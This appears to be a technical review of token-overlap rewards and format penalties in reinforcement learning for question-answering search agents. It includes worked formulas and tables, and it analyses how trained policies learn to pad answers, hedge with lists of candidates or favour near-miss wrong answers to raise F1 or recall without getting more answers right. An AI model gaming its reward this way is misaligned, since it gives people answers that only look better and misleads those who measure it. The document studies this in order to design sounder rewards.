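# Token-overlap rewards and format penalties in reinforcement learning for question answering

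## How a model is trained against a reference answer

Reinforcement learning gives each of a model's outputs a number, called the reward, and adjusts the model so that behaviour with a high reward becomes more likely. Since 2025, several research groups have applied it to language models that answer factual questions, usually with a search tool. A program can compute the reward by counting the words that the model's answer shares with the reference answer, a short correct answer stored in the dataset. This is called a token-overlap reward, where "token" just means a word. Trainers usually add a format check, a program that tests whether the output has the tags and structure they asked for.

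Counting the words an answer shares with the reference saves the expense of having people read the answers or building a second model to grade them. But the count only roughly measures whether an answer is right, and training pushes the model to raise the count. Most of the evidence about the effects of this training comes from search agents (models that write their own search queries) with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, so the findings may not carry over to much larger ones.

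### One question, start to finish

The model being trained is called the policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing what to output. A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, including its reasoning, searches and final answer.

In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters to search Wikipedia. One of their examples is the question "When did the last king from Britain's House of Hanover die?", with the reference answer "20 June 1837". The question comes from Bamboogle, which they kept for testing, but a training question goes through the same steps, followed by an update to the policy.

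The prompt tells the policy to reason inside one pair of tags, put its final answer inside another pair, and wrap any search query in special markers. When the policy writes the closing query marker, generation pauses while a retriever fetches matching passages and the software inserts them into the text. The policy then continues writing with those passages in its context. In the printed example, the policy split the problem into who the last king was and when he died. Its first query retrieved passages that pointed to William IV, and its second retrieved the date of his death. The policy then wrote "20 June 1837" between the answer tags.

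Song and colleagues print a second attempt beside the first, from a model they had trained to imitate worked solutions. That model wrongly identified George III as the last Hanoverian king, correctly looked up the date of his death, and answered "29 January 1820".

Some rollouts end without an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) limited each rollout to ten turns and 8,192 tokens. When they began training a 0.8-billion-parameter model, 62 to 68% of rollouts reached the token limit, and 72 to 75% produced no valid answer.

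Each rollout gets a single reward, which in this set-up depends only on the final answer, so a good search query gets no reward by itself. The training software leaves the retrieved Wikipedia passages out of the loss, because the policy did not write them and does not need to learn to reproduce them.

### Finding the answer before scoring it

A rollout like the one above is about two hundred words long, and only three of them are the answer. If the scoring program compared the whole text with the reference, the score would depend mostly on the other words. Searching the text for the correct date would also be unreliable, because a rollout could mention that date and then reject it. The program therefore has to identify where the answer begins and ends.

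Training on mathematics has the same problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model, describes asking the model to put its final result in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that simple rules can verify it. The verifier in *Omni-R1* (2026) finds a marker such as "Final Answer:", extracts the text after it, removes stock openings like "Answer is", and compares the rest with the reference answer. A separate format reward depends only on whether the output is well-formed and parsable.

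The format check is primarily there to make scoring possible, but trainers also use it to control the policy's behaviour. Song and colleagues require the reasoning and the answer to sit in separate tags, with only a short final answer inside the answer tags, so that the answer can be extracted. To control behaviour, they also forbid garbled text and forbid the policy from writing its own "retrieved" documents without having searched.

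A rollout that fails the check is malformed. Jayadas and colleagues score a missing answer as 0, the same as a wrong one, so a malformed rollout can earn nothing even when its reasoning contains the right date. Other designs subtract points for malformed output or add a small reward for correct formatting, and the choice matters a good deal.

### Turning two strings into a number

The program normalises the answer and the reference before comparing them. Nearly everyone uses the procedure from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. A copy of its code, Naver's *Official evaluation script for v1.1 of the SQuAD dataset*, puts the text in lower case, deletes punctuation, removes the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces, in that order. The procedure is crude, because it deletes punctuation without leaving a space, so "20/06/1837" becomes the single word "20061837",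 and it removes the "A" from "Hepatitis A" as if it were an article.

Several scores are then possible. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the normalised answer equals the reference and 0 otherwise. Cover exact match is 1 if the reference appears anywhere inside the answer. Word recall is the share of the reference's words that the answer contains, and word precision is the share of the answer's words that the reference contains. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to

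F1 = 2 × shared words / (answer words + reference words)

If s is the number of shared words, a the length of the answer and r the length of the reference, then precision P is s/a and recall R is s/r. Their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), is 2s/(a + r). With no shared words, the score is 0.

Here is what these definitions give for some possible answers to the Hanover question, measured against "20 June 1837".

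| Answer | EM | Cover EM | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1837 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| June 20, 1837 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| William IV died on 20 June 1837 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 20 June 1820 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 26 June 1830 (death of George IV) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 29 January 1820 (death of George III) | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20/06/1837 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

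Recall and F1 ignore word order, so a date written in the American order still earns credit, but it fails exact match. The answer in the last row is correct but fails on every measure. George IV's date gets a third of the credit because he also died in June. Repeating a word doesn't help, because scoring code on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, counts a repeated word only as often as it occurs in both strings, while every repetition adds to the answer's length.

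Many datasets list more than one acceptable answer, and the program then takes the best score over the list. *SQuAD* (2016) shows why this is needed. Crowdworkers supplied at least two additional answers for each development and test question. When the researchers scored one human answer against the others on the test set, exact match was only 77.0% and F1 was 86.8%. Most mismatches were differences in wording rather than disagreements about the answer. For example, one person would write "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough", which scores 0 for exact match and 0.67 for F1. The rules have barely changed since, and *BOS Summary* (2026) uses the same normalisation, formula and maximum over references.

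### From scores to an update

The reward now has to change the policy. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a method for this that many search agents use, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). (Song and colleagues trained mainly with a different algorithm, Reinforce++, and ran GRPO as a comparison.) The policy attempts the same question G times, and the program scores each rollout. Rollout i, with reward r_i, then receives a group-relative advantage:

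A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage raises the probability of the text the policy wrote in that rollout, and a negative one lowers it. The algorithm clips the change to limit each update, and often adds a penalty, the KL term, for drifting from the starting model.

Suppose four rollouts of the Hanover question end with William IV's date, George IV's date, George III's date, and no answer. Their F1 rewards are 1, 0.33, 0 and 0, and their advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. An exact-match reward also favors the correct rollout, giving it an advantage of +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each.

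If another failure replaces the correct rollout, the F1 rewards are 0.33, 0, 0 and 0, and George IV's date receives +1.73, the same as the correct answer received under exact match. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the reward's size, so the best of several wrong answers can be reinforced as strongly as a correct one. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a widely used training library, warns that this division can have a related effect, biasing training according to how difficult a question is.

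Under exact match, the same four rollouts all score 0, so the advantage formula gives zero divided by zero. This happens whenever all the rewards are equal, including when all four answers are correct, because each reward then equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual convention of setting all the advantages to 0 in this case. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the objective is then zero whatever the policy's parameters, so its gradient is also zero and only the KL penalty, if there is one, can still change the policy.

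This is common. Early in training, the small model of Jayadas and colleagues matched the reference exactly in fewer than 5% of its rollouts, and they used groups of five. If every rollout had a 5% chance of success, all five would fail 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). The real share is higher because some questions are harder than others. F1 leaves fewer groups with identical scores because it can give different wrong answers different scores, though, as George IV's date shows, those differences may have nothing to do with historical accuracy.

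### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank at least one pair of policies in the set in opposite order by expected reward. They prove that over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), two reward functions are hackable unless one of them is constant.

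The table above contains such a pair. A policy that correctly answers "William IV died on 20 June 1837" earns 0.60, while one that wrongly answers "20 June 1820" earns 0.67. Token F1 is therefore hackable with respect to correctness, and the theorem makes it unlikely that any easily computed substitute would be unhackable. The definition only requires that such a pair exist, so experiments are needed to show whether training finds the worse policy. The everyday meaning of hacking is somewhat wider, since it also covers a policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays the same.

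### Where overlap rewards came from

F1 was first used in question answering to grade systems, and the SQuAD paper used it only for that. Within a year or so, other researchers were training models on it.

In *Ask the Right Questions*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017) trained a model to rewrite questions for an answering model with fixed parameters, and rewarded the rewriter with the token F1 of the resulting answer. On a set of *Jeopardy!* clues, this raised F1 by 11.4 points over the answering model alone. The successful rewrites resembled old search-engine techniques, such as reducing words to their stems, and looked little like natural paraphrases. *Learning to Coordinate Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents for Diverse Query Reformulation* (2018) also rewarded question rewriting with token F1, while *Exploring Fluent Query Reformulations with Text-to-Text Transformers and Reinforcement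 Learning* (2020) used character-level F1 instead.

*DCN+* (Xiong, Zhong and Socher, 2017) applied the reward to the answering model itself. Such models learned to predict where the reference answer starts and ends in a document, and every other position counted as equally wrong. If the reference was "the Golden State Warriors team of 2017", then "Warriors" was no better than "history", whereas F1 gives "Warriors" 0.29 and "history" 0. *DCN+* combined the F1 reward with the older position-based objective, because the policy hardly learned from the F1 reward alone. The gain from the mixture was modest. Removing it lowered exact match on SQuAD by 0.7 points and F1 by 1.0 point.

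*R³* (2017) used a stepped reward to train a component that ranks passages. The reward was 2 for an exact match, the F1 score for partial overlap, and −1 for no overlap.

In *Reinforced Mnemonic Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2017) pointed out a weakness in the DCN+ scheme, which subtracts the score of the model's own best guess from the reward. If that guess is "Denver Broncos" and the sampled answer is "champion Denver Broncos", the sampled answer is acceptable, but its net reward is negative, so training makes it less likely. They instead reinforced whichever of the two answers scored higher. GRPO compares each answer's score with a group average, but it can also discourage a partly right answer that scores below that average.

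Researchers began training search agents with these scores in 2025. As Jayadas and colleagues recount, Search-R1 rewarded exact match only, while ReSearch used token F1 and gave a small reward to well-formed answers that share no word with the reference. *R1-Searcher* also settled on F1. The 2017 model DCN+ could only select a span of the given document, so a program could always score its output. A language model can write anything, including pages of reasoning with no answer at the end, so the format check became part of the reward.

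## What overlap scores pay for: near misses, padding and lists

Training on an overlap score pushes a policy towards the text with the highest average score. The highest-scoring text is the correct answer in the same words as the reference, but a policy often does not know the correct answer, or may phrase it differently from the dataset. In those cases, the scoring formula determines what the policy should write instead.

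### Near misses

For the Hanover question, whose reference answer is "20 June 1837", the wrong date "20 June 1838" gets a token F1 of 0.67, while a seven-word sentence containing the right date gets only 0.60.

F1 can score a wrong answer above a correct one that contains extra words. If the reference has r words and an answer gets one of them wrong, its F1 is (r − 1)/r. A correct answer with e extra words scores 2r/(2r + e), which is lower when e exceeds 2r/(r − 1). The correct answer therefore scores lower once it has four extra words for a three-word reference, or three for a five-word reference. This can't happen with a one-word reference, because a wrong word scores zero.

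A single wrong word lowers F1 less when the reference is longer. An answer with one wrong word out of ten still scores 0.90, whether that word is a preposition or the only name in the answer. Adding a word can also reverse the meaning while lowering the score only slightly. If the reference is "20 June 1837", the answer "not 20 June 1837" scores 0.86.

Partial credit is sometimes reasonable, as when a model answers "Warriors" instead of "Golden State Warriors". But counting shared words can't distinguish a shortened correct answer from a wrong one with similar wording.

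Some benchmarks have changed F1 to stop it from rewarding answers with the wrong numbers. *DROP* (2019), a reading test with many numeric answers, sets F1 to 0 when the numbers in the answer and the reference do not match, even if other words do. *IIRC* (2020), a dataset of questions whose source passage leaves out some of the necessary information, adopted the same rule. This rule could remove the credit for an answer with the wrong year, if the code treats the year inside a date as a number.

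HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles, in effect replaces F1 with exact match on yes-or-no questions. Its scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, sets F1 to 0 if either string is "yes", "no" or "noanswer" after normalisation and the two strings differ. This only matters when one of the strings is longer, because a bare "yes" against "no" would score 0 anyway. Under plain F1, "yes no" scores 0.67 whichever answer is correct, so a policy could get two-thirds of the reward on every such question by always giving that answer. The script scores it 0. It also gives 0 to "Yes, both were American" when the reference is "yes", although the answer may well be correct and would score 0.40 under plain F1.

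PyTerrier, a toolkit for search experiments, includes the same function. The documentation for AgentFly, a library for training agents, mentions special handling of these three answers in its question-answering reward. The F1 formula that Song and colleagues give for their reward has no such exception, even though more than half of their training questions came from HotpotQA.

### Padding

Once an answer contains the reference, extra words don't lower its word recall or cover exact match score, but they do lower its token F1. With a three-word reference, one extra word lowers F1 to 0.86 and ten lower it to 0.38, while a hundred-word answer that includes the reference scores 0.06. Extra words lower F1 most when the reference is short. For example, "London, England" scores 0.67 against "London".

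Song and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with exact match, cover exact match and token F1 as the answer reward. The policy trained with cover exact match often wrote long responses that contained the correct answer and irrelevant information. They list this among the problems that led them to tighten their format rules.

Their test scores offer a rough check on padding. An answer that contains the reference plus other words passes cover exact match but fails exact match, so the gap between the two scores is the share of such answers. On HotpotQA, the gap was 11.6 points for the policy trained on cover exact match, 7.4 for F1 and 7.0 for exact match. This suggests that training on cover exact match led to padding, and that F1's penalty for extra words was large enough to prevent most of it. But on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar dataset, the gap was 7.4 points under cover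 exact match and 8.2 under F1, so the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Total response length doesn't help settle this. It was greatest under F1, presumably because it includes the reasoning as well as the answer.

A policy can add words to its answers without hedging. In *SanSi* (2026), the reward treated an answer of at least two words as equivalent to the same answer with one word added. After training with the version of the reward that did best on exact match, 17.5% of answers contained the reference plus further words, up from 2.0% before training. A typical one was "Dr. Socrates (1935)", where the reference was "Dr. Socrates". A grader accepted 95.6% of these longer answers as correct and marked 1.2% as hedged.

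Training with another version of the reward doubled the length of the answers. Exact match dropped by 22.9 points, to 9.6, and F1 dropped by 10.4 points, to 29.1. Yet the grader accepted 37.5% of the answers, compared with 37.0% before training. The overlap scores fell because the answers were written differently, not because more of them were wrong.

### The claim that exact match causes long answers

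Two papers on search agents blame exact match for padding, which is odd, because exact match pays nothing for a padded answer.

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, trained search agents on documents from a language model that imitates a search engine, which avoids the cost of real queries. They report that an exact-match reward often produced excessively long answers in preliminary experiments, since a longer answer was more likely to include the correct one, so they switched to token F1. They gave no reward for format because the policy consistently wrote well-formed responses without one.

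Under strict exact match, a longer answer has no such advantage, because a single extra word reduces the score to 0. Cover exact match encourages the behaviour that Sun and colleagues describe, so they were probably using some form of cover matching. However, they never define the reward they gave up, and they define exact match only in the part on evaluation, where it is strict. This inference fits the results of Song and colleagues, who found that strict exact match led to shorter responses than either of the other two scores.

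In the second paper, *LeTS*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) add rewards for individual search steps to a reward for the final answer. They chose F1 for the final answer on the grounds that exact match is "known to induce reward hacking", citing Song and colleagues. But Song and colleagues report long answers under *cover* exact match. They criticise strict exact match as too strict for open-ended questions and report that it gave weaker test results.

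The evidence for padding is about cover matching. It gives no reason to think that strict exact match also encourages padding, so it is not a basis for choosing between F1 and strict exact match.

### When a list beats a single answer

A policy that cannot decide between several answers can write them all. Suppose that it lists k candidates of m words each, that they have no words in common, and that one of them is the reference. The answer then has km words and shares m of them with the reference, so

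F1 = 2m / (km + m) = 2 / (k + 1)

A list of two candidates that includes the reference scores an F1 of 0.67, a list of three 0.50 and a list of four 0.40. A list without the reference scores 0. If a list of k candidates includes the reference with probability S, its expected F1 is 2S/(k + 1).

Adding another candidate with probability p of being right changes the expected F1 to 2(S + p)/(k + 2). This is an improvement if p > S/(k + 1), that is, if p is more than half the expected F1 of the list so far.

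Suppose a policy has three candidates in mind, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected rewards are:

| Answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Cover exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Best two | 0 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Under F1, adding the second candidate raises the expected score because its 0.3 chance of being right is more than half the current expected score of 0.40. Adding the third lowers the expected score because 0.2 is less than half of 0.47. Under cover exact match, adding any candidate with some chance of being right raises the expected score, so the ideal answer is as long as the software allows. Exact match never rewards listing several candidates.

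Under F1, a list's expected reward is always less than twice that of the best candidate alone, because no candidate is likelier than the best one and S is therefore at most k times its probability. A policy that is more than two-thirds sure of its best candidate should not list at all, because the remaining probability totals less than half of that candidate's expected reward. Listing therefore raises the expected reward mostly on hard questions and for weak models.

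Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy derived the same threshold in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014). They proved that a classifier with accurate probabilities maximises F1 by attaching a label to an item whenever the label's probability is at least F/2, where F is the best F1 the classifier can achieve. Since F cannot exceed 1, the threshold is never above 0.5, and for a weak classifier it can be very low. They also extended the result to labels that depend on one another, as they do when a question has a single correct answer. In that case, the theorem gives the same rule as the calculation above.

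They point out that whether to include one candidate therefore depends on the others. A label with probability 0.1 belongs in the output if no other label is likelier. But if many other labels have probability 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is close to 1/3, so the same label should be left out.

Another theorem from Lipton and colleagues shows that a classifier with no information, which gives every item the same probability, maximises its expected F1 by labelling everything positive. Their example is tagging biomedical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 subject labels. A classifier that has lost the information it needs to recognise a rare label maximises expected F1 by attaching that label frequently, which they call far from desirable. The equivalent in question answering is a policy with ten equally likely guesses, which scores 0.10 on average if it gives one guess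 and 0.18 if it gives all ten.

A policy does not have to work any of this out. It only has to write a list now and then, and the update does the rest. Suppose that four rollouts of a question end with the correct answer, a two-item list that includes it, and two wrong answers. They earn 1, 0.67, 0 and 0, and their group-relative advantages are +1.35, +0.58, −0.96 and −0.96. Training makes the list more likely, though less strongly than the correct answer. If the first rollout had also been wrong, the list would have received +1.73. (Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it doesn't maximise expected F1 exactly, so the thresholds are only a guide to where training will end up.)

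### Commas, slashes and "or"

These calculations assume that the separators between candidates cost nothing. That is true of commas followed by a space, since normalisation deletes the commas. The word "or" survives normalisation and counts as an extra word. For the best two candidates above, the expected F1 is:

| Words per candidate | Best candidate only | Two, with a comma | Two, with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
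| 1 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

If the candidates are joined with "or", listing them lowers the reward when each is one word long, leaves it unchanged when each is two words long, and still raises it when each is three words long.

A missing space is more expensive, because "London,Paris" becomes the single word "londonparis" and earns 0 against either city.

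When candidate answers share words, listing them lowers F1 less, because the policy only has to repeat the part that differs. Suppose the correct answer is 20 June of either 1837 or 1838, and the policy gives each year equal probability. Choosing one year scores 0.83 on average, since even the wrong year scores 0.67. "20 June 1837, 1838" scores 0.86 every time. "20 June 1837 or 1838" scores 0.75, and "20 June 1837/1838" scores 0.67 because the two years merge into one word. Whether hedging scores higher than choosing one year can therefore depend on punctuation that no reader would think important.

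### Training on recall, with and without a length penalty

Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence about padding and lists in *MASKSEARCH*, which compares three answer rewards. They trained search agents in two stages. In the first, the agents searched for information to fill in one to four blanks in a Wikipedia passage. In the second, they answered questions from HotpotQA. Training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with 16 rollouts per question. Half of the total reward came from a format check and half from the answer.

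Their first answer reward was word recall. Their second was recall minus a penalty for length:

reward = recall − 0.2 × min(max(log₂(a / 8r), 0), 4)

where a is the length of the answer and r the length of the reference. The penalty is 0 until the answer is eight times as long as the reference. After that it grows by 0.2 each time the length doubles, up to a maximum of 0.8. The third reward came from a judge, the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored each answer 1 or 0 for agreement with the reference.

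Each of the three rewards was used to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained with plain recall padded its answers with irrelevant information, making them much longer. Its recall rose, but a judge rated its answers well below those of the other two policies. The length penalty made answers much shorter, but the policy could still raise its score by listing possible answers within the permitted length.

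This is unsurprising, because the formula lets the policy write 24 words without penalty when the reference has three, which is enough for eight separate dates. A ninth date would lower the reward by 0.034, so it would be worth adding if it had more than a 3.4% chance of being right. The penalty discourages rambling, but it doesn't apply to a list of up to eight dates, whereas F1 would give only 0.22 to a list of eight that included the right answer.

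The policy trained with the judge scored 34.71 points higher than the one trained on recall and 19.48 points higher than the one with the length penalty. The comparison somewhat favors the judge-trained policy, because Wu and colleagues also used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model for the evaluation. A policy that had learned that judge's preferences would score well whether or not its answers were better. The difference between the other two policies doesn't have this problem, since neither was trained against a judge. That difference is about 15 points, so the penalty closed less than half of the gap between plain recall and the judge.

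The judge's instructions also cover lists. For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, they give an example of an incorrect response that lists both daughters along with Susan and Einstein. A wordy or hesitant answer counts as correct if it includes the right names and nothing that contradicts them. None of the overlap scores can distinguish harmless extra words from wrong names.

Wu and colleagues abandoned word recall as a reward because a policy could inflate it, but they still use it in their main results to compare their method with others.

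Hedging within a length limit also occurred outside question answering, in a model that rewrites users' queries for a video search service (*CoRe*, 2026). In a pilot, the rewriter learned to append clauses that mentioned several things the user might have meant. The relevance model that supplied the reward had a mild bias towards word overlap, and the videos users clicked on tended to cover more topics than those they ignored, so a broader query matched the clicked videos better. The service cut each query off at a maximum length before scoring it, so text beyond the limit had no effect on the reward, and the rewards did not reveal that the queries were getting too long.

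*LongTraceRL* (2026) tested a remedy that does not involve length. It added a rubric-based reward to the final-answer reward, but only for rollouts with a correct answer. Applying the rubric reward to every rollout instead lowered the average test score from 59.0 to 57.1, even though the combined training reward ended up higher. The paper's explanation is that the policy drifted towards listing entities from the context that resembled the reference ones. This is an interpretation of the training curves, as the paper does not count the lists.

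### Putting a price on extra words

Wu and colleagues did not try token F1, so their experiment does not show how much it would have helped. The clearest comparison of recall with F1 comes from a different task. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools, and scored its calls against a reference sequence. The questions needed 3.15 calls on average. With a reward that did not penalize unnecessary calls, the policy made 18.33 calls per question, about half of them repeats. Its recall was 98%, but 97% of its attempts used up the limit of 16 calls without producing an answer. Three versions of the reward that used F1 reduced the average to between 3.06 and 3.16 calls, and every attempt finished.

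Adding a precision term had a very large effect here, but this is an easy case for F1. The policy trained on F1 had an F1 of up to 95 out of 100 against the reference tools, so it was seldom uncertain about which tools to call, and a policy that is nearly certain of its answer gains nothing by listing several. A small model is uncertain much more often on factual questions.

F1 penalizes extra text only if the scoring program counts it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training models to critique other models' answers, with a reward for similarity to human critiques. When the similarity score was recall, the model wrote far too many critiques. When the score used F1, the model began repeating identical critiques late in training. The researchers then instructed the model that computed the similarity to check for repeated arguments first.

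Word-level F1 can also fail to penalize repetition, depending on its definition. Under the usual definition, writing "20 June 1837" twice lowers the score to 0.67. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) defines F1 on the *set* of words in each string, so the repeated date still scores 1.00.

Other researchers have penalized length more steeply. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name, in its own words, the emotions of people in videos. The score uses emotion wheels, diagrams that group similar emotion words, so that "happy" can match "joyful". During training, the model began to write long strings of emotion words. Synonyms neither raised nor lowered its score, and each additional word was another chance to match the reference.

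They tried multiplying the score by one of three penalties, each of which applies when the answer has more emotion words than the reference. If a is the number in the answer and r the number in the reference, the penalties are 1/(a − r + 1), r/a and log r / log a. An answer with six emotion words against a reference with three keeps 25%, 50% or 61% of its score.

All three penalties stopped the overlong answers and lowered the model's score only slightly, from 68.39 without a penalty to between 67.60 and 68.05 with one. The drop may not be real, since the test used the same kind of score that had encouraged the long answers. In repeated runs, the three penalties scored within about 0.3 points of each other, so there is no good reason to rank them by accuracy. Lian and colleagues advise against the first, which is usually the strictest, because it caused the reward to degrade. Under the third,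 which they describe as the loosest, any answer longer than the reference loses its entire score when the reference contains a single emotion, because log r is then 0.

The penalty in *MASKSEARCH* starts at eight times the length of the reference, whereas the others start at the first extra word.

The earlier calculation shows how heavily a reward must penalize lists to remove the incentive to produce them. A list of k equally likely candidates is k times as likely to include the reference as any one of them, so listing raises the expected reward unless a successful list scores 1/k or less. Token F1 gives a successful list 2/(k + 1), which is more than 1/k for any list of two or more. It therefore rewards lists less than recall or cover matching does, especially long ones, but a short list can still beat the best single guess when the policy is unsure. Word recall multiplied by the penalty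 r/a would give exactly 1/k, which would remove the incentive.

A model may not learn a behaviour even when its reward encourages it. In *SanSi*, whose reward was not plain F1, the grader marked at most 0.7% of answers as hedged under every version of the training reward.

The steeper length penalty that eliminates lists would also widen the advantage that F1 already gives a short wrong answer over a correct one in a full sentence. Multiplying recall by r/a would lower the score of "William IV died on 20 June 1837" from 0.60 to 0.43, while the wrong date "20 June 1838" would keep its 0.67 because it is no longer than the reference.

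## Combining the answer score with a format check

An overlap score can't be computed without an answer, so the trainer has to choose another reward for rollouts that fail the format check. That choice determines how the reward for a malformed rollout compares with the reward for a wrong answer in the correct format. Published formulas that look similar can push the policy in different directions after GRPO normalises the rewards, and some make wrong answers more likely.

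### What the check rejects

*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) includes the code for its format check. The check counts the opening and closing tags around the reasoning, search queries, retrieved passages and answer, and rejects the rollout if any pair of counts differs. It then steps through the tags to check their order. The rollout must start with reasoning, and each block of reasoning must lead to a search query or the answer. Retrieved passages must follow a query, and more reasoning must follow the passages. Only whitespace may appear between blocks.

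A rollout can therefore fail the format check even if it contains a readable answer. If the policy writes "20 June 1837" between the answer tags but puts a stray sentence just before them, the rollout is malformed. A rollout that reaches the length limit mid-reasoning, without giving an answer, is also malformed. The check ignores the text inside the tags, so it doesn't stop policies from filling them with anything.

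### Penalties, floors and gates

The harshest designs give malformed output a negative reward. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to search the live web. The reward was the answer's F1 score if the output was well formed, while malformed output got −1 even if its answer was right.

Song and colleagues add the penalty to the answer score instead. A malformed rollout gets F1 − 2, which is −1 if the answer is right and −2 if it is wrong. They apply the penalty only in the second of two training stages. The first stage uses 350 questions and does not score the answer. Its reward is 0.5 for correct format plus 0.5 for searching at least once, so the policy has already been trained on the format before the penalty applies.

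Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) mix the two approaches in *From Storage to Access*. They trained models to answer questions from an incomplete set of facts, with an answer score of 0.6 × EM + 0.4 × F1. Well-formed output gets a small bonus, and malformed output loses 1.0. If a program cannot parse the output, the penalty overrides the answer score.

Other designs never go below zero. ReSearch gives a well-formed answer its F1 score, or a format floor of 0.1 if the F1 is 0, and gives malformed output nothing. The *LeTS* reward of Zhang and colleagues is 0.9 × F1 + 0.1 for well-formed output and 0 otherwise. The two agree on completely right and completely wrong answers, but ReSearch can give an answer with slight overlap less than one with none. For example, an 18-word answer that shares one word with a three-word reference has an F1 of 0.095, which is just below the 0.1 floor. Under the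 *LeTS* formula, any overlap raises the reward.

A plain weighted sum scores the answer and the format independently. Cao, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-K1*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to extract entities and relations from scientific papers. The reward was 0.1 for each of two tags, 0.1 for an answer in the right data format (JSON) and 0.7 × F1, where F1 compared sets of extracted items rather than words. A wrong but well-formed output earned 0.3. In the *MASKSEARCH* experiments, where format made up half of the reward, such an output could earn 0.5.

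In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a hard gate that multiplies F1 by 1 if the output is well-formed and by 0 if it is malformed, so well-formed output still gets no reward if its F1 is 0.

Two further designs appear to make the value of good format depend on whether the answer is right. Jin and colleagues give a right answer 1 if it is well formed and 1 − λ if it is malformed, and a wrong answer λ if it is well formed and 0 if it is malformed. In *CAS*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2026) start from exact match, subtract 0.2 if a right answer has format errors, and add 0.2 if a wrong answer has none. A wrong answer with format errors gets 0.1 if it has its answer tags. They describe the deduction as a way to prevent reward hacking.

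Both rewards can be written as weighted sums. The four cases of Jin and colleagues equal (1 − λ) × EM, plus λ if the output is well-formed, so good format adds λ whether the answer is right or wrong. The *CAS* reward is the same with λ = 0.2, except for the extra 0.1.

The table gives the reward for each combination, where "right" means a perfect answer score and "wrong" means a score of 0. The malformed columns cover outputs in which the program can still find the answer. For *Agents-K1*, these are outputs missing only the reasoning tag.

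| Used by | Reward | Right, well-formed | Right, malformed | Wrong, well-formed | Wrong, malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | F1; −1 if malformed | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Song and colleagues, stage 2 | F1; F1 − 2 if malformed | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Ying and colleagues | 0.6 EM + 0.4 F1, plus a bonus b; minus 1 if malformed | 1 + b | 0, or −1 if severe | b | −1 |
| ReSearch | F1, or 0.1 if F1 = 0; 0 if malformed | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
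| Zhang and colleagues | 0.9 F1 + 0.1; 0 if malformed | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cao and colleagues | 0.7 F1, plus up to 0.3 for format | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Wu and colleagues | F1; 0 if malformed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jin and colleagues | (1 − λ) EM, plus λ if well-formed | 1 | 1 − λ | λ | 0 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.8 EM, plus 0.2 if well-formed; 0.1 for answer tags alone if wrong | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 or 0 |

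The designs differ most in how they reward a right answer in bad format, which earns 0.9 in one design and −1 in two others. In the weighted sum, a wrong answer in good format earns more than a right answer in bad format when λ is above 0.5. At λ = 0.8, the wrong answer earns 0.8 and the right answer earns 0.2.

### One malformed rollout in five

GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of its group, so the reward for one malformed rollout changes the advantages of all the others. Suppose four well-formed rollouts of a question have F1 scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0, and a fifth is malformed and has no answer.

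Under the hard gate, the fifth answer gets 0. The mean is 0.24 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.24/0.32 = −0.75. If the fifth answer gets −1, the mean falls to 0.04 and the standard deviation rises to 0.60, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.07. If it gets −2, the mean falls to −0.16, so a reward of 0 is above average and each wrong answer has an advantage of +0.17.

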